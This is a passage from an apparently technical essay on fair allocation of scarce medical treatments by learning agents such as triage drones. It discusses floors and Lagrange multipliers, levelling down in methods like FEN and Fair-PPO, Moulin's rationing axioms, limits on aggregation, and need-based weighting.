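With floors for all classes, the stable class gets 0.2, the same as under the weighted sum of logarithms, which gave (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and 20.4 expected survivors. Slightly more patients are expected to survive with the floors because the urgent class gets only its minimum. If capacity grows, all the extra treatments go to critical patients until every one has been treated.

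Floors also have to change with capacity. With only six treatments, floors of 0.2 would use all six and leave none to allocate by priority. With fewer than six, the floors would be impossible to meet. A concave welfare function would instead scale down every class's allocation.

### The price of a floor

Learning algorithms usually enforce a constraint by putting a price on it, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. With multipliers λ_U and λ_S for the urgent and stable floors, the drones maximize

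3x_C + 2x_U + x_S + λ_U(x_U − 0.2) + λ_S(x_S − 0.2).

The effective weights are now 3 for the critical class, 2 + λ_U for the urgent class and 1 + λ_S for the stable class. The critical class is well above its floor, so it needs no multiplier. If any effective weight were higher than the others, the drones would serve that whole class first. They split their treatments as (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) only if all three effective weights equal 3, so λ_U = 1 and λ_S = 2.

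A floor's multiplier is also the amount by which the weighted sum falls per unit increase in the floor. With a multiplier of 2, raising the stable class's floor by 0.1 moves one treatment from a critical patient to a stable one and lowers the weighted sum by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

But the correct multipliers don't select the correct allocation. Substituting them gives

3(x_C + x_U + x_S) − 0.2 − 0.4 = 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0

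for every allocation that uses all twelve treatments, including (1, 0.2, 0). If λ_S is 1.9, the stable class gets nothing. If it is 2.1, the drones treat all ten stable patients before anyone else.

This causes a problem for the usual training method, *primal-dual* learning. The agents improve their policy under the current multipliers, and the algorithm then raises the multiplier for any class below its floor and lowers it for any class above. A policy that responds fully to each change will swing between starving the stable class and serving it first. The average over many rounds can come close to (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) even if no single policy does. A designer can deploy a random mixture of the policies, or replace the weighted sum with a strictly concave objective, which has only one best allocation at the correct multipliers. Changing the multipliers slowly also reduces the swings.

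### Floors for people who need repeated visits

Researchers have tested minimum guarantees for the people served in *restless bandits*, which are models of many separate "arms", such as patients, whose condition changes whether or not a health worker visits. A planner can visit only a few at each step. These models have no team of agents, but they involve the same scarcity as the multi-agent problem.

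Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated 100 arms over 1,000 steps with ten visits per step. A standard method ranks arms by their *Whittle index*, a measure of how much a visit would help, and visits the top ten. Almost half the arms never got a visit, while about 30% got more than fifty. When the arms represent patients, neglect can lower a patient's rank further, because the patient may decline to a point where a visit does little good.

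Their remedy guarantees each arm a minimum number of visits in every window of L steps. The planner follows the index until an arm is about to miss its minimum, then visits that arm instead of the lowest-ranked of the ten arms due for a visit at that step. With a minimum of two visits, this method achieved more than simpler baselines when L was 30 or 50. The minimum hurt performance when L was 15, because 100 arms need 200 visits and the planner has only about 150 in 15 steps, so it could not meet the minimum for every arm. When L is 50, the minimum takes up 40% of the visits and the index can allocate the rest.

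*Planning to Fairly Allocate* (2021) guarantees every arm the same minimum probability of a visit at each step. It caps that minimum at the number of visits divided by the number of arms, so the guarantee is never impossible to meet. In the triage problem, the cap would be 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4, and a minimum set that high would leave no capacity to allocate by priority.

*Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Xiong and Li, 2023) comes closer to the case of priority classes. Its algorithm has to learn how the arms behave while meeting the floors. In one simulation, three classes of 100 arms each had floors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the share of steps with a visit. Meeting the floors took 60 of the 100 visits available per step, leaving 40 for wherever they earned the most reward. The algorithm lost the least reward among the methods compared, and each class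 eventually stayed above its floor.

The guarantee covers only the long run. Wang and colleagues prove that the total shortfall below a floor grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. In the simulation, however, one arm was still below its floor about 6,500 steps into a run of 25,600. A good average later would do little for patients neglected early on.

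They also simulated 20 patients with sleep apnoea, with a budget of five interventions per step to help them keep using their breathing machines. The floors were random numbers between 0.1 and 0.7. If each patient had a separate draw, the floors would add up to about eight interventions per step, more than the budget. Wang and colleagues report that the floors held after a while, but they plot only two patients.

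These difficulties support the objection in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) that a designer can rarely know the right minimum in advance.

### Levelling down

Another way to protect neglected classes is to limit or penalize inequality. Treating critical patients worse narrows the gap between them and stable patients, although it does not bring the stable class any closer to its floor.

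Philosophers use the term *levelling down* for achieving equality by making some people worse off and no one better off. Someone who cares only about equality would have to prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where everyone is better off by different amounts. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that prediction systems often equalize performance between groups by levelling down, and that researchers have rarely tried to justify it.

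The triage problem shows how this could happen. Suppose the stable patients are out of range, and the reward is the weighted sum minus k times the gap between the highest and lowest service rates. The lowest rate is zero whatever the drones do. If k is between 1 and 5, the best allocation is (0.6, 0.6, 0). If k is above 5, the best policy is not to fly at all, because raising the critical and urgent rates together by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the weighted sum and 0.1k to the penalty. All three classes then get equal service, but only because none gets any, and the stable patients are no better off than before.

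### FEN: a reward for staying close to the average

Jiang and Lu's Fair-Efficient Network, or FEN, was an early attempt to build fairness into multi-agent deep learning. In their 2019 paper, a controller for each agent switches between one sub-policy that pursues the agent's own reward and others that explore fairer behaviour. The controller's reward is

(ū ÷ c) ÷ (ε + |uᵢ ÷ ū − 1|),

where uᵢ is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the average over all agents, c is a scaling constant and ε is a small positive number. The numerator rewards the success of the whole group, and the denominator penalizes an agent for being either above or below average. FEN therefore protects the agents, unless a designer replaces their rewards with those of the people served.

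The numerator only partly guards against levelling down. Suppose c = 1 and ε = 0.1, and two agents have incomes of 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.4 and each agent is 50% away from it, so each receives a reward of 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.67. If the better-off agent's income drops to 0.2, both receive 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2. The reward triples although one agent has lost two thirds of its income and the other has gained none.

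Results for FEN vary a lot between tests. *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (Ekpo, La and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for three simulated hospital workers with different skills. Under a strong fairness penalty, FEN completed 43% of tasks, against 8% to 11% for two other fairness methods, and divided the work more evenly, which is the opposite of levelling down. But the standard deviation across the four runs was 44 percentage points, so some runs must have gone well and others very badly. When the workers were equally skilled and the penalty was milder, one worker under FEN did only 4% of the tasks.

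### Fair-PPO: narrowing the gap between groups

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Fair-PPO, a version of the standard PPO algorithm that penalizes the difference in average reward between two groups. One part of the penalty covers rewards already collected, and the other covers predicted future rewards.

The penalties were tested in a game where agents grow and eat berries, and half the agents can move only every second turn. The penalties reduced the gap between slow and fast agents by up to 50% to 60%. However, under the four fairest policies, the slow agents earned 44% to 53% less reward than under ordinary PPO, and the fast agents earned 45% to 56% less. If both groups lose half their reward, the absolute gap between them also halves, but the ratio stays the same. Most of the improvement could therefore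 be levelling down, with only a slight shift in favour of the slow agents.

La Malfa and colleagues present the similar losses as a shared sacrifice. It is hard to see what the slow agents got in return.

A different penalty, which compares a game in which no agent is slow with one in which all are, led to smaller losses and some gains. Two of the four fairest policies under this penalty left both groups better off than under PPO. Slow agents gained 18% under one policy and 5% under the other, while the other agents gained 5% and 1%. So penalties don't always level down, but this one left more unfairness in place.

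In a later version of the paper, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) added a hospital simulation that is closer to triage. Three learning agents send patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors between wards, for 300 patients a day. Patients have high, medium or low priority, and waiting counts more heavily for those with higher priority. Some also have impaired mobility. The penalty protects patients, not agents, but it applies only to the gap between patients with and without impaired mobility. It does not compare the priority classes, so low-priority patients as a group could still lose out.

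| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap, impaired and unimpaired |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, smallest gap | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| Fair-PPO, more weight on future rewards | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The policy with the smallest gap treated 35% fewer patients than PPO and 71% fewer than SOTO, the two-network method of Zimmer and colleagues. A hospital that treats fewer patients has less treatment to distribute unequally, so this looks like levelling down. The averages for the two groups would show whether it is, but La Malfa and colleagues report only the difference between them.

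There is also reason to doubt that the penalty caused the fall. In a second comparison, which measured the gap within each priority level, ordinary PPO treated only 63.9 patients a day. The unexplained difference between the two PPO results is larger than the difference between PPO and the fairest Fair-PPO policy. In the second comparison, one version of Fair-PPO treated 64.2 patients a day and had a smaller gap than PPO among high-priority patients (5.19 against 5.32) and low-priority ones (7.44 against 8.10), but a slightly larger gap among those in between. Those figures suggest that the penalty made service slightly more equal overall without reducing the number of patients treated.

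### Constraints on inequality with adjustable multipliers

A fixed penalty may turn out too weak or too strong, so some recent methods let a multiplier adjust it during training. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, trained three simulated hospital workers to resuscitate a patient and required Jain's index of their workloads to reach a threshold. This protects the workers. Each result is an average over five runs:

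| Training | Task success | Jain's index of workloads |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Fixed penalty of 30 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Threshold of 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Threshold of 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Threshold of 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

With no penalty, the index is at its lowest possible value. The index ignores how much work gets done, so task success is needed to detect levelling down. Task success never fell below its rate without a penalty, which suggests that the team did share the work.

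The evidence that the thresholds held is weaker. AdaFair-MARL reportedly met the 0.75 threshold in 99% of test episodes, but its average index was 0.67, and it would have to be at least 0.74 if that were true. At the strictest threshold, the multiplier was at its upper limit of 20 in every run. That value is between the two fixed penalties, neither of which got the index above 0.47, so the final size of the penalty can't explain the improvement. How the penalty changed during training, or how the two methods define it, may matter more.

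Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, also protect agents. They object that indices such as Jain's don't show who is treated unequally. Their own measure takes the amount by which each agent's outcome is above or below a tolerance band around the average, and calculates how much of this excess would have to move between agents to make it equal for all of them.

If four agents receive (1, 1, 0, 0), each is 0.5 away from the average, so the measure is zero, its best possible value. A learner could therefore satisfy the constraint while leaving half the agents with nothing. Moving 0.2 from the second agent to the third gives (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0) and raises the measure to 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues say that their measure satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, but this transfer from a richer to a poorer agent makes the score worse.

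Their experiments did not go that way. In one of them, four agents take turns on a single server. WQMIX is a variant of QMIX, and COMA trains a central critic. The figures are averages over 100 runs:

| Method | Share of time the server is in use | Worst-off agent's share | Best-off agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| COMA | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| COMA with the constraint | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
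| FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| FEN with the constraint | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| WQMIX with the constraint | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Random actions produce near-equality mostly by leaving the server idle, which is a form of levelling down. When the constraint was added to FEN, the worst-off agent gained and the server stayed as busy as before. With WQMIX, the server became much busier but the worst-off agent's share halved, even though the constraint was meant to make service fairer. Even in the best constrained case, the worst-off agent got 0.05, whereas an equal split would have given it nearly 0.24.

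Nguyen and colleagues updated the multiplier more slowly than the policy to reduce oscillation. They also tested caps on the multiplier and found that low caps left the worst-off agents with little, while raising the cap beyond about 12 to 15 made hardly any difference.

### Priorities and equal outages on a power grid

None of these experiments combines class weights with a fairness constraint. *Fairly Extreme* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2023) combines the two, but it solves an optimization problem directly, without learning. It models a damaged power grid whose operator has to cut supply to some customers, and it tests 9,765 damage patterns on a small network with ten groups of customers.

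Giving two groups a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1 reduced the favoured groups' share of the outages from 15.8% to 9.8%. The outages moved to the other groups, and Jain's index of the outages hardly changed (0.23 before, 0.24 after).

Sundar and colleagues then added a fairness constraint with a setting ε that runs from 0 (no constraint) to 1 (equal outages for all). For ten groups, ε = 0.8 amounts to requiring a Jain's index of about 0.75. At that setting, the favoured groups bore 17.0% of the outages without weights and 4.7% with them, so the weights still had a strong effect under a demanding constraint. These percentages don't show how much power the favoured groups lost, because total outages may have grown.

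In the worst case, the constraint increased the total outage by 24% at ε = 0.1 and by 402% at ε = 0.9. Sundar and colleagues report these increases only for the problem without weights. At ε = 0.9, no solution existed for 1,715 of the damage patterns.

Levelling down is a real possibility here. If a broken line leaves one neighbourhood in the dark, the operator can't restore its supply but can still make outages more equal by disconnecting others. Some of the extra outages may have helped someone, though, since relieving one neighbourhood can require larger cuts elsewhere. Only a comparison of each group's outages before and after would distinguish the two cases.

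### How to rule out levelling down

Egalitarians usually answer the levelling-down objection by saying that they care about welfare as well as equality, so they can regret an inequality and still oppose removing it when too much welfare would be lost. A reward function can similarly include an efficiency term, but as FEN's reward showed, that term also needs enough weight to discourage levelling down.

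Strong Pareto limits how large a penalty for unequal service can be. One such penalty subtracts k times the gap between the highest and lowest service rates from the weighted sum. Each unit of extra service to the class with the highest rate then adds that class's weight to the score and subtracts k. If the stable class could have the highest rate, k must be below 1 for extra service always to raise the score. But in the original triage problem, with everyone in range, any k below 1 leaves the allocation at (1, 0.2, 0), and any k above 1 moves it to 0.4 for each class. A penalty weak enough to satisfy strong Pareto in every case is therefore too weak to protect the stable class. A designer who is sure that the critical class will always have the highest rate can use any k below 3.

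Alpha-fairness and generalized Gini functions with positive weights need no such limit, because their scores rise when any class's service rate rises. A weighted sum with feasible floors also passes the test, because more service to any class raises the sum and can't push another class below its floor.

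## Whether priority weights and fairness can be combined

The weighted sum 3x_C + 2x_U + x_S gives service rates of (1, 0.2, 0) a score of 3.4. If the critical and stable classes swap service rates, the score falls to 1.4. Anonymity requires the two allocations to rank equally, so the weighted sum violates it, as does any welfare function whose weights depend on class labels. The theorems that lead to prioritarianism and leximin usually assume anonymity, so they don't cover such functions directly. Without anonymity, the argument of Blackorby and colleagues still leads to a sum with one term for each class, but each class can have its own function g, as in the weighted sum of logarithms.

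Priority also conflicts with the Pigou-Dalton principle. In service rates, a small shift of treatment from a better-served class to a worse-served one is a pure transfer, which the principle counts as an improvement, so only 0.4 for every class can be best. The weighted sum of logarithms violates the principle because it ranks (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) above (0.5, 0.4, 0.3).

No objective that favours critical patients in service rates can also satisfy Pigou-Dalton in those rates. Such an objective may still satisfy the principle on another measure of well-being, and the appropriate measure depends on what the weight is meant to represent.

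### Three readings of a triage weight

If critical patients have a weight of 3 because they are worse off, their chance of survival already contains that information. The designer can then drop the weight and apply a prioritarian or leximin ranking to survival, which preserves anonymity. Keeping the weight as well counts the same fact twice. Under alpha-fairness on survival, urgent patients start to take treatments from the critical class at an α of about 2.2 without the class weights and about 4.3 with them.

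The weight may instead measure how much a patient gains from treatment. If weights are proportional to survival gains, the drones maximize the expected number of survivors. Anonymity again holds for survival, since every expected life counts equally. Plain addition is then legitimate, and the drones save the most people by leaving the stable class unserved.

A weight may also express a special entitlement, such as a hospital's promise to treat its own staff first. *A Characterization of a Family of Rules* (Thomson, 2006) lists income, family responsibility, health status and record of service as characteristics that can make unequal awards fair even when claims are equal. The label itself matters morally in such cases, so giving up anonymity is deliberate. Weights can then be added to any of the welfare functions, but the prioritarian argument doesn't determine their size. *Priority and proportionality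 in bankruptcy* (Flores-Szwagrzak and colleagues) notes that such characteristics are formally outside the model, whereas under proportionality only the size of a claim matters.

Two cases help identify which reading a clinician has in mind. In the first, a critical patient would barely benefit from treatment. A clinician who gives priority to the worse off would keep this patient first, but one who gives priority to benefit would not. In the second, a patient labelled stable becomes as ill as a critical patient and would gain as much from treatment. Both clinicians would raise this patient's priority, but one who treats priority as an entitlement would leave it with whoever held it before.

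### What rationing rules allow

Economists who study rationing have worked out how unequally a rule can treat people and still be coherent. In a rationing problem, a rule divides a supply that is too small to meet every claim. The main theorem is in Moulin (2000), *Priority Rules and Other Asymmetric Rationing Methods*. An earlier version of the paper, Moulin (1998), was titled *Priority Rules and Other Inequitable Rationing Methods*.

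The theorem does not assume anonymity. It uses four other axioms:

- *Homogeneity*: if every claim and the supply double, every award doubles.
- *Consistency*: if one claimant leaves with their award and the others divide the rest by the same rule, their awards stay the same. Suppose a dispatcher splits treatments equally among three classes but puts critical patients first when only two classes are waiting. Twelve treatments for three classes of ten give (4, 4, 4). Once the urgent class leaves with its four, the rule would give all eight remaining treatments to the critical class, so it is inconsistent.
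- *Composition down*: if the supply turns out smaller than expected, dividing it from scratch gives the same result as treating the announced awards as the new claims.
- *Composition up*: if more supply arrives, dividing the new total from scratch gives the same result as keeping the first awards and dividing the extra according to unmet claims.

Thomson shows that an obvious way to combine claims with priority fails both composition axioms. The rule multiplies each claim by a weight and shares the supply in proportion to the results, with no one getting more than they claimed. Suppose the claims are 6 and 2, and the second claimant's weight is twice the first's. A supply of 6 gives awards of 4 and 2. If the supply then drops to 4, applying the rule to the original claims gives 2.4 and 1.6, but treating the awards of 4 and 2 as the claims gives 2 each.

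When the supply is divisible, the rules that satisfy all four axioms sort the claimants into ordered tiers, which Moulin calls priority classes, and meet every claim in one tier before giving anything to the next. Within a tier of three or more claimants, the rule must be proportional, equalize what claimants get (*uniform gains*), or equalize what they go without (*uniform losses*). Gains and losses can carry fixed weights. A tier of two claimants allows a wider range of rules.

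Suppose 12 critical, 6 urgent and 2 stable patients are waiting, all classes are in one tier, and there are ten treatments:

| Rule | Critical | Urgent | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Uniform gains | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Uniform losses | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Uniform gains with weights 3, 2 and 1 | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The uniform losses rule gives the stable class nothing, even though the rule has no weights and treats equal claims equally. A small class can therefore be neglected without anyone having ranked it last.

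Several designs for learning agents correspond to members of this family. Maximizing the weighted sum of rewards, when trips are equal, puts each class in its own tier. Equalizing service rates gives the proportional rule, since a class's service rate is its award n divided by its claim c. Maximizing the weighted sum of the logarithms of service rates gives uniform gains with weights. Because ln(n/c) = ln n − ln c, the size of a class, c, only adds a constant, and awards stay in proportion to the class weights until some class is fully served. If service is divisible, a rule can therefore use class weights, satisfy all four axioms and give every class some service.

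A rule that sets a floor on service rates is not in the family. Suppose three classes have ten claims each, every class has a floor of 0.2, and critical patients, listed first, get priority for whatever remains. Twelve treatments delivered together are split (8, 2, 2). If they arrive in two lots of six, the first lot is split (2, 2, 2), leaving each class with eight unmet claims. Applying the same rule to those claims splits the second lot (2.8, 1.6, 1.6), for a total of (4.8, 3.6, 3.6). A dispatcher therefore has to keep track of what each class has already received, or the floors will be applied again with every delivery.

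### When treatments come one at a time

A drone can deliver only whole treatments. Moulin proved that when units are indivisible, only *priority rules* satisfy consistency and the two composition axioms. These rules put the claimants in a fixed order and meet each one's whole claim before moving to the next.

The axioms exclude taking turns, as a small example shows. Two critical patients and one stable patient are waiting, and the dispatcher plans to treat a critical patient, then the stable one, then the other critical one. After the first treatment, one patient is left in each class and the stable patient is next. Composition up therefore requires that when one patient in each class is waiting and only one treatment is available, it goes to the stable class.

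Now suppose the dispatcher announces two treatments, one for each class, and a flight fails. If we again treat the awards as claims, there is one treatment for two patients, one in each class. Composition down requires it to go to the critical class, because that class would have received the treatment if there had been only one from the start, so no rule can meet both requirements.

If a trained policy is deterministic, hands out single treatments and satisfies the three axioms, it will therefore give the lower classes no treatments for as long as patients in the higher classes use up the capacity. Ordinary training does not ensure that a network satisfies the axioms, so a given trained policy may not behave this way.

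A dispatcher that sees only unmet claims automatically satisfies composition up, since it chooses each flight without knowing what came before, but it need not satisfy composition down. For example, serving the class with the longest queue is deterministic, needs no memory and eventually reaches everyone, but it violates composition down. *Fair queuing*, in which each user gets one unit per round, needs a record of who has had a turn. *Fair Queuing and Other Probabilistic Allocation Methods* studies a version of each rule that settles ties or the order within a round at random, and characterizes the longest-queue version partly by its independence from history. *Balanced allocation methods for claims problems with indivisibilities* describes deterministic rules, called M-down methods, that satisfy consistency and composition down and still divide units in a balanced way.

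Another solution is to allocate units at random. Moulin (2002), in *The proportional random allocation of indivisible units*, shows that all three axioms hold if each unit goes to a claimant with probability proportional to their unmet claim. In the triage problem, this means drawing patients' names from a hat, so each of the thirty has a 0.4 chance of treatment. Moulin finds that this is the only fair method among the random rules that satisfy the axioms.

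It also ignores class weights, and a weighted lottery doesn't satisfy the axioms. If two critical patients hold three tickets each and one stable patient holds one, the stable patient gets a single available treatment with probability 1/7, or 14%. If the dispatcher instead draws two winners, loses a flight, and redraws between them with the same tickets, the stable patient's chance is 9%. This difference violates composition down, but a designer could reasonably accept that, or avoid it by keeping the order of the original draw.

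Records of past service or waiting time can serve the same purpose as chance. Weighted fair queueing and accumulating priorities both use such records to decide who comes next, and CEDA's drones observe how long each patient has waited. The theorem also takes claims and claimants as fixed, but a patient's condition can change. A strict order by current condition may still reach neglected stable patients, but only after they become critical.

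Moulin's theorem is weak evidence that trained drones will starve anyone of service, because it does not apply to a dispatcher that randomizes, takes past allocations into account, or responds to a cancelled flight in a way that violates composition down.

### Small gains for many patients

A separate conflict is over whether tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, assume *replication invariance*, which means that the ranking of two outcomes stays the same if every person in both is copied the same number of times. They prove that anyone who accepts this assumption and rejects such sacrifices has to accept maximin, which has the opposite defect of ignoring how much everyone else loses.

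Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2009) explain the difficulty with an example in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. A hundred people have a well-being of 0 and four hundred have 200. Suppose it is always an improvement to raise one of the poorest people by 3 while lowering each of the richest by 1. Doing this a hundred times, once for each poor person, leaves the poor at 3 and the rich at 100. Every step is an improvement, so the starting point can't be better than the end, even though the rich lose 40,000 in total and the poor gain only 300.

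Now take five people. Someone who allows any adding up across people will probably rank (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) above (3, 100, 100, 100, 100), since one person loses 3 and four gain 100 each. But copying those five people a hundred times gives exactly the two outcomes from the larger case, which were ranked the other way.

This result does not require anonymity, so adding class weights doesn't avoid it. When classes are compared by service rate, the favoured class is also the better-off one. Suppose welfare is the unweighted sum of the logarithms of each patient's chance of treatment. If about 1,800 critical patients each go from a 60% to a 60.1% chance, their gains outweigh one stable patient's fall from 20% to 1%. Giving critical patients extra weight lowers the number needed to outweigh that loss.

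A designer might try to keep numbers out of it by giving each class a single term. This is what the triage examples have done so far, and it made no difference because the classes were the same size. Suppose there are 100 critical, 10 urgent and 10 stable patients, still with twelve treatments and class weights of 3, 2 and 1:

| Objective on service rates | Critical | Urgent | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
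| Weighted sum, one term per patient | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, one term per class | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weighted logarithms, one term per patient | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Weighted logarithms, one term per class | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Maximin | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A weighted sum with one term per class can neglect the class it was meant to favour. A treatment raises the service rate of the critical class by only 0.01 but raises the rate of either smaller class by 0.1, and a class weight of 3 is too small to make up the difference. Per-delivery rewards avoid this problem, but a designer who rescaled them by class size to make the classes comparable would reintroduce it. The harm would be greatest in a disaster with unusually many critical patients.

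### Attempts to limit aggregation

One response is to give up replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a *geometric Gini* ranking, in which the best-off person has a weight of 1, the next best-off 2, the next 4 and so on. With three people, the worst-off has a weight of 4 and the other two have a combined weight of 3, so a gain for the worst-off outweighs an equal or smaller loss for each of the others. Larger gains for the others can still outweigh a loss for the worst-off. Siddique and colleagues used the same weights, which halve at each step from worst-off to best-off, for learning agents.

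The ranking changes with the size of the population. It places (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but if each person is copied once, it places four people at 5 above two at 3 and two at 10, by 75 to 66. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, gives a more extreme example with a population of a million, using the square root of well-being and weights that fall by only about 1% from each person to the next. Raising the worst-off person from 90 to 100 then outweighs a fall from 300 to 100 for 999,000 others. Rank weights that look reasonable for three classes can therefore amount to maximin for thousands of patients, and a large favoured class would have almost no influence on the ranking.

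Sakamoto distinguishes two ways in which the number of people who gain might matter. Under *quantitative aggregation*, a large enough gain for some fixed number of people outweighs a small loss to one person, however large the population is. Quantitative aggregation is incompatible with even a minimal limit on aggregation, with or without replication invariance. In a big enough population, alternately applying the aggregation principle and the limit leads to an outcome that is worse for everyone but ranks at least as high as the original. Under *ratio aggregation*, the gain has to reach some fraction of the population. Ratio aggregation can be combined with the limit if the designer drops replication invariance.

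His proposed ranking scores an outcome by

λ × (sum of uᵢ − θ over everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average well-being),

where θ is a threshold and λ, which can vary with the size of the population, is between 0 and 1. Take a service rate of 0.2 as the threshold and set λ at 0.5. One stable patient's fall from 0.2 to 0 costs about 0.1 points. If everyone else gains 0.001, the average adds at most 0.0005, however many of them there are. If everyone else gains 0.3, it adds about 0.15 and the stable patient loses out. Enlarging the favoured class therefore doesn't let trivial gains win, but substantial gains for most of the population still can. Sakamoto acknowledges that the rule can also approve of a terrible sacrifice by one person if nearly everyone else gains enough.

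Fleurbaey and colleagues offer a different solution, which keeps replication invariance but restricts where gains can be added up across people. Their *poverty shortfall* ranking minimizes the total amount by which people fall below a threshold, measured in concave units, and considers gains above the threshold only to break ties. Gains to any number of critical patients above the threshold therefore can't outweigh a gain to one stable patient below it. This ranking is the closest match to a guaranteed minimum, and unlike a strict floor, it still ranks allocations when capacity is too small to bring everyone up to the threshold. Its drawback is that a very small benefit to one person just below the threshold justifies bringing everyone else down to it.

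Another approach, proposed by Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon, is based on individual complaints. A person's complaint against an outcome is how far it leaves them below the best they could have had, measured in concave units, and the aim is to make the largest complaint as small as possible. The size of a class doesn't affect the strength of its members' complaints. If complaints come from comparing outcomes two at a time, using square roots, (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15). Because this ranking is a cycle, there is no best policy for an agent to learn.

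Comparing each outcome with every feasible outcome removes the cycle. In the triage problem, with survival as the measure, this gives service rates of about (0.7, 0.5, 0), which favors urgent patients more than maximin does because treatment helps them a lot. But removing an unchosen option can now change which of the remaining options is chosen. The three authors disagree about whether that is acceptable.

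Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, accepts that prioritarians cannot escape the dilemma and looks for a weaker limit. Under some concave functions, an enormous gain to one well-off person can outweigh any harm to someone badly off. Nojoumian rules this out by requiring the function to have an upper bound, which in the alpha-fairness family means an α above 1. The bound matters when returns can grow without limit, as bandwidth might, but much less for service rates, which can't exceed 1. It also doesn't protect a neglected class from a large favoured one, because enough small gains can still add up to outweigh a large loss.

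Nojoumian raises an objection that also applies to Sakamoto's ranking. If the total value of many small benefits has a ceiling, the importance of saving one person from danger depends on how many others are in danger. For a fleet of drones, a patient's claim could then weaken simply because more patients had arrived.

### Weighting by need

Economists face a similar weighting problem when they compare the incomes of different households. A family of four needs more income than a single person to live equally well, so researchers divide its income by a factor that reflects its needs. They must then decide how much the family should count in the total. Ebert (1997), in *Social Welfare when Needs Differ*, characterized four methods by their axioms. According to Trannoy's (2003) summary in *About the Right Weight of the Social Welfare Function when Needs Differ*, anonymity leads to weighting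 households by the number of members, while extending the Pigou-Dalton principle to transfers between different types of household leads to weighting them by need.

Shorrocks (2004), in *Inequality and Welfare Evaluation of Heterogeneous Income Distributions*, describes the conflict as one between two principles. Under *equity preference*, moving income to someone with a lower standard of living raises social welfare if it doesn't reverse who is worse off. Under the *compensation principle*, replacing a person with someone who has different needs but the same standard of living leaves social welfare unchanged. Shorrocks proves that no smooth welfare function satisfies both when needs differ.

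Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 12, and the second needs twice as much income to live equally well. Their living standards are then 10 and 6. Moving 2 units of income to the second person changes these to 8 and 7, which is an improvement under equity preference. But the first person loses 2 and the second gains only 1, and a sum of logarithms ranks the result lower (8 × 7 is less than 10 × 6). A function with a kink where living standards are equal can satisfy both principles. For example, 0.4 times the total living standard plus 0.6 times the minimum rises from 10 to 10.2. The weight on the total must be below 0.5 here, because the needier person turns income into living standards half as efficiently.

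Shorrocks keeps the compensation principle for judging welfare. Equity preference does not depend on how efficiently people convert resources, and if transfers cost nothing, it implies that no one should have a higher living standard than the most severely disabled people.

Need factors let a triage designer favour critical patients without giving up anonymity. The designer divides each class's service rate by a need factor of 3, 2 or 1, instead of multiplying its welfare by that number. A critical patient with a 0.6 chance of treatment is then as well served, relative to need, as a stable patient with a 0.2 chance. Maximin on these adjusted rates gives treatment rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the classes with factors 3, 2 and 1. As the welfare function approaches maximin, class weights applied outside it lose their effect, but need factors inside the measure keep theirs.

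With other concave functions, the effect depends on the curvature. Alpha-fairness on the adjusted rates gives (0.50, 0.41, 0.29) at α = 2, the same allocation as ordinary class weights of 3, 2 and 1. At α = 1 it gives 0.4 to every class, and below 1 it favours the stable class. This fits another result in Shorrocks. If two people have equal incomes, moving income from the needier one to the other should lower welfare, but a sum of concave terms ensures this only if the function bends more sharply than a logarithm.

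At α = 2 the critical class is still worst off relative to need, at 0.17 against 0.29 for the stable class, yet moving another treatment to it would lower the score. Equity preference fails. A designer can restore it by multiplying each class's term by its need factor as well as dividing its rate:

3g(x_C/3) + 2g(x_U/2) + g(x_S).

For any strictly concave g, the best allocation is now (0.6, 0.4, 0.2). The drawback is that the critical class counts three times, which violates anonymity on the adjusted rates.

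The same step would repair Yu and colleagues' function. That function could starve the stable class because it counted the critical class as three people and credited each with the class's full service rate. If the three copies split that rate instead, moving treatments between classes no longer changes the total, and a generalized Gini function with decreasing weights is highest at (0.6, 0.4, 0.2).

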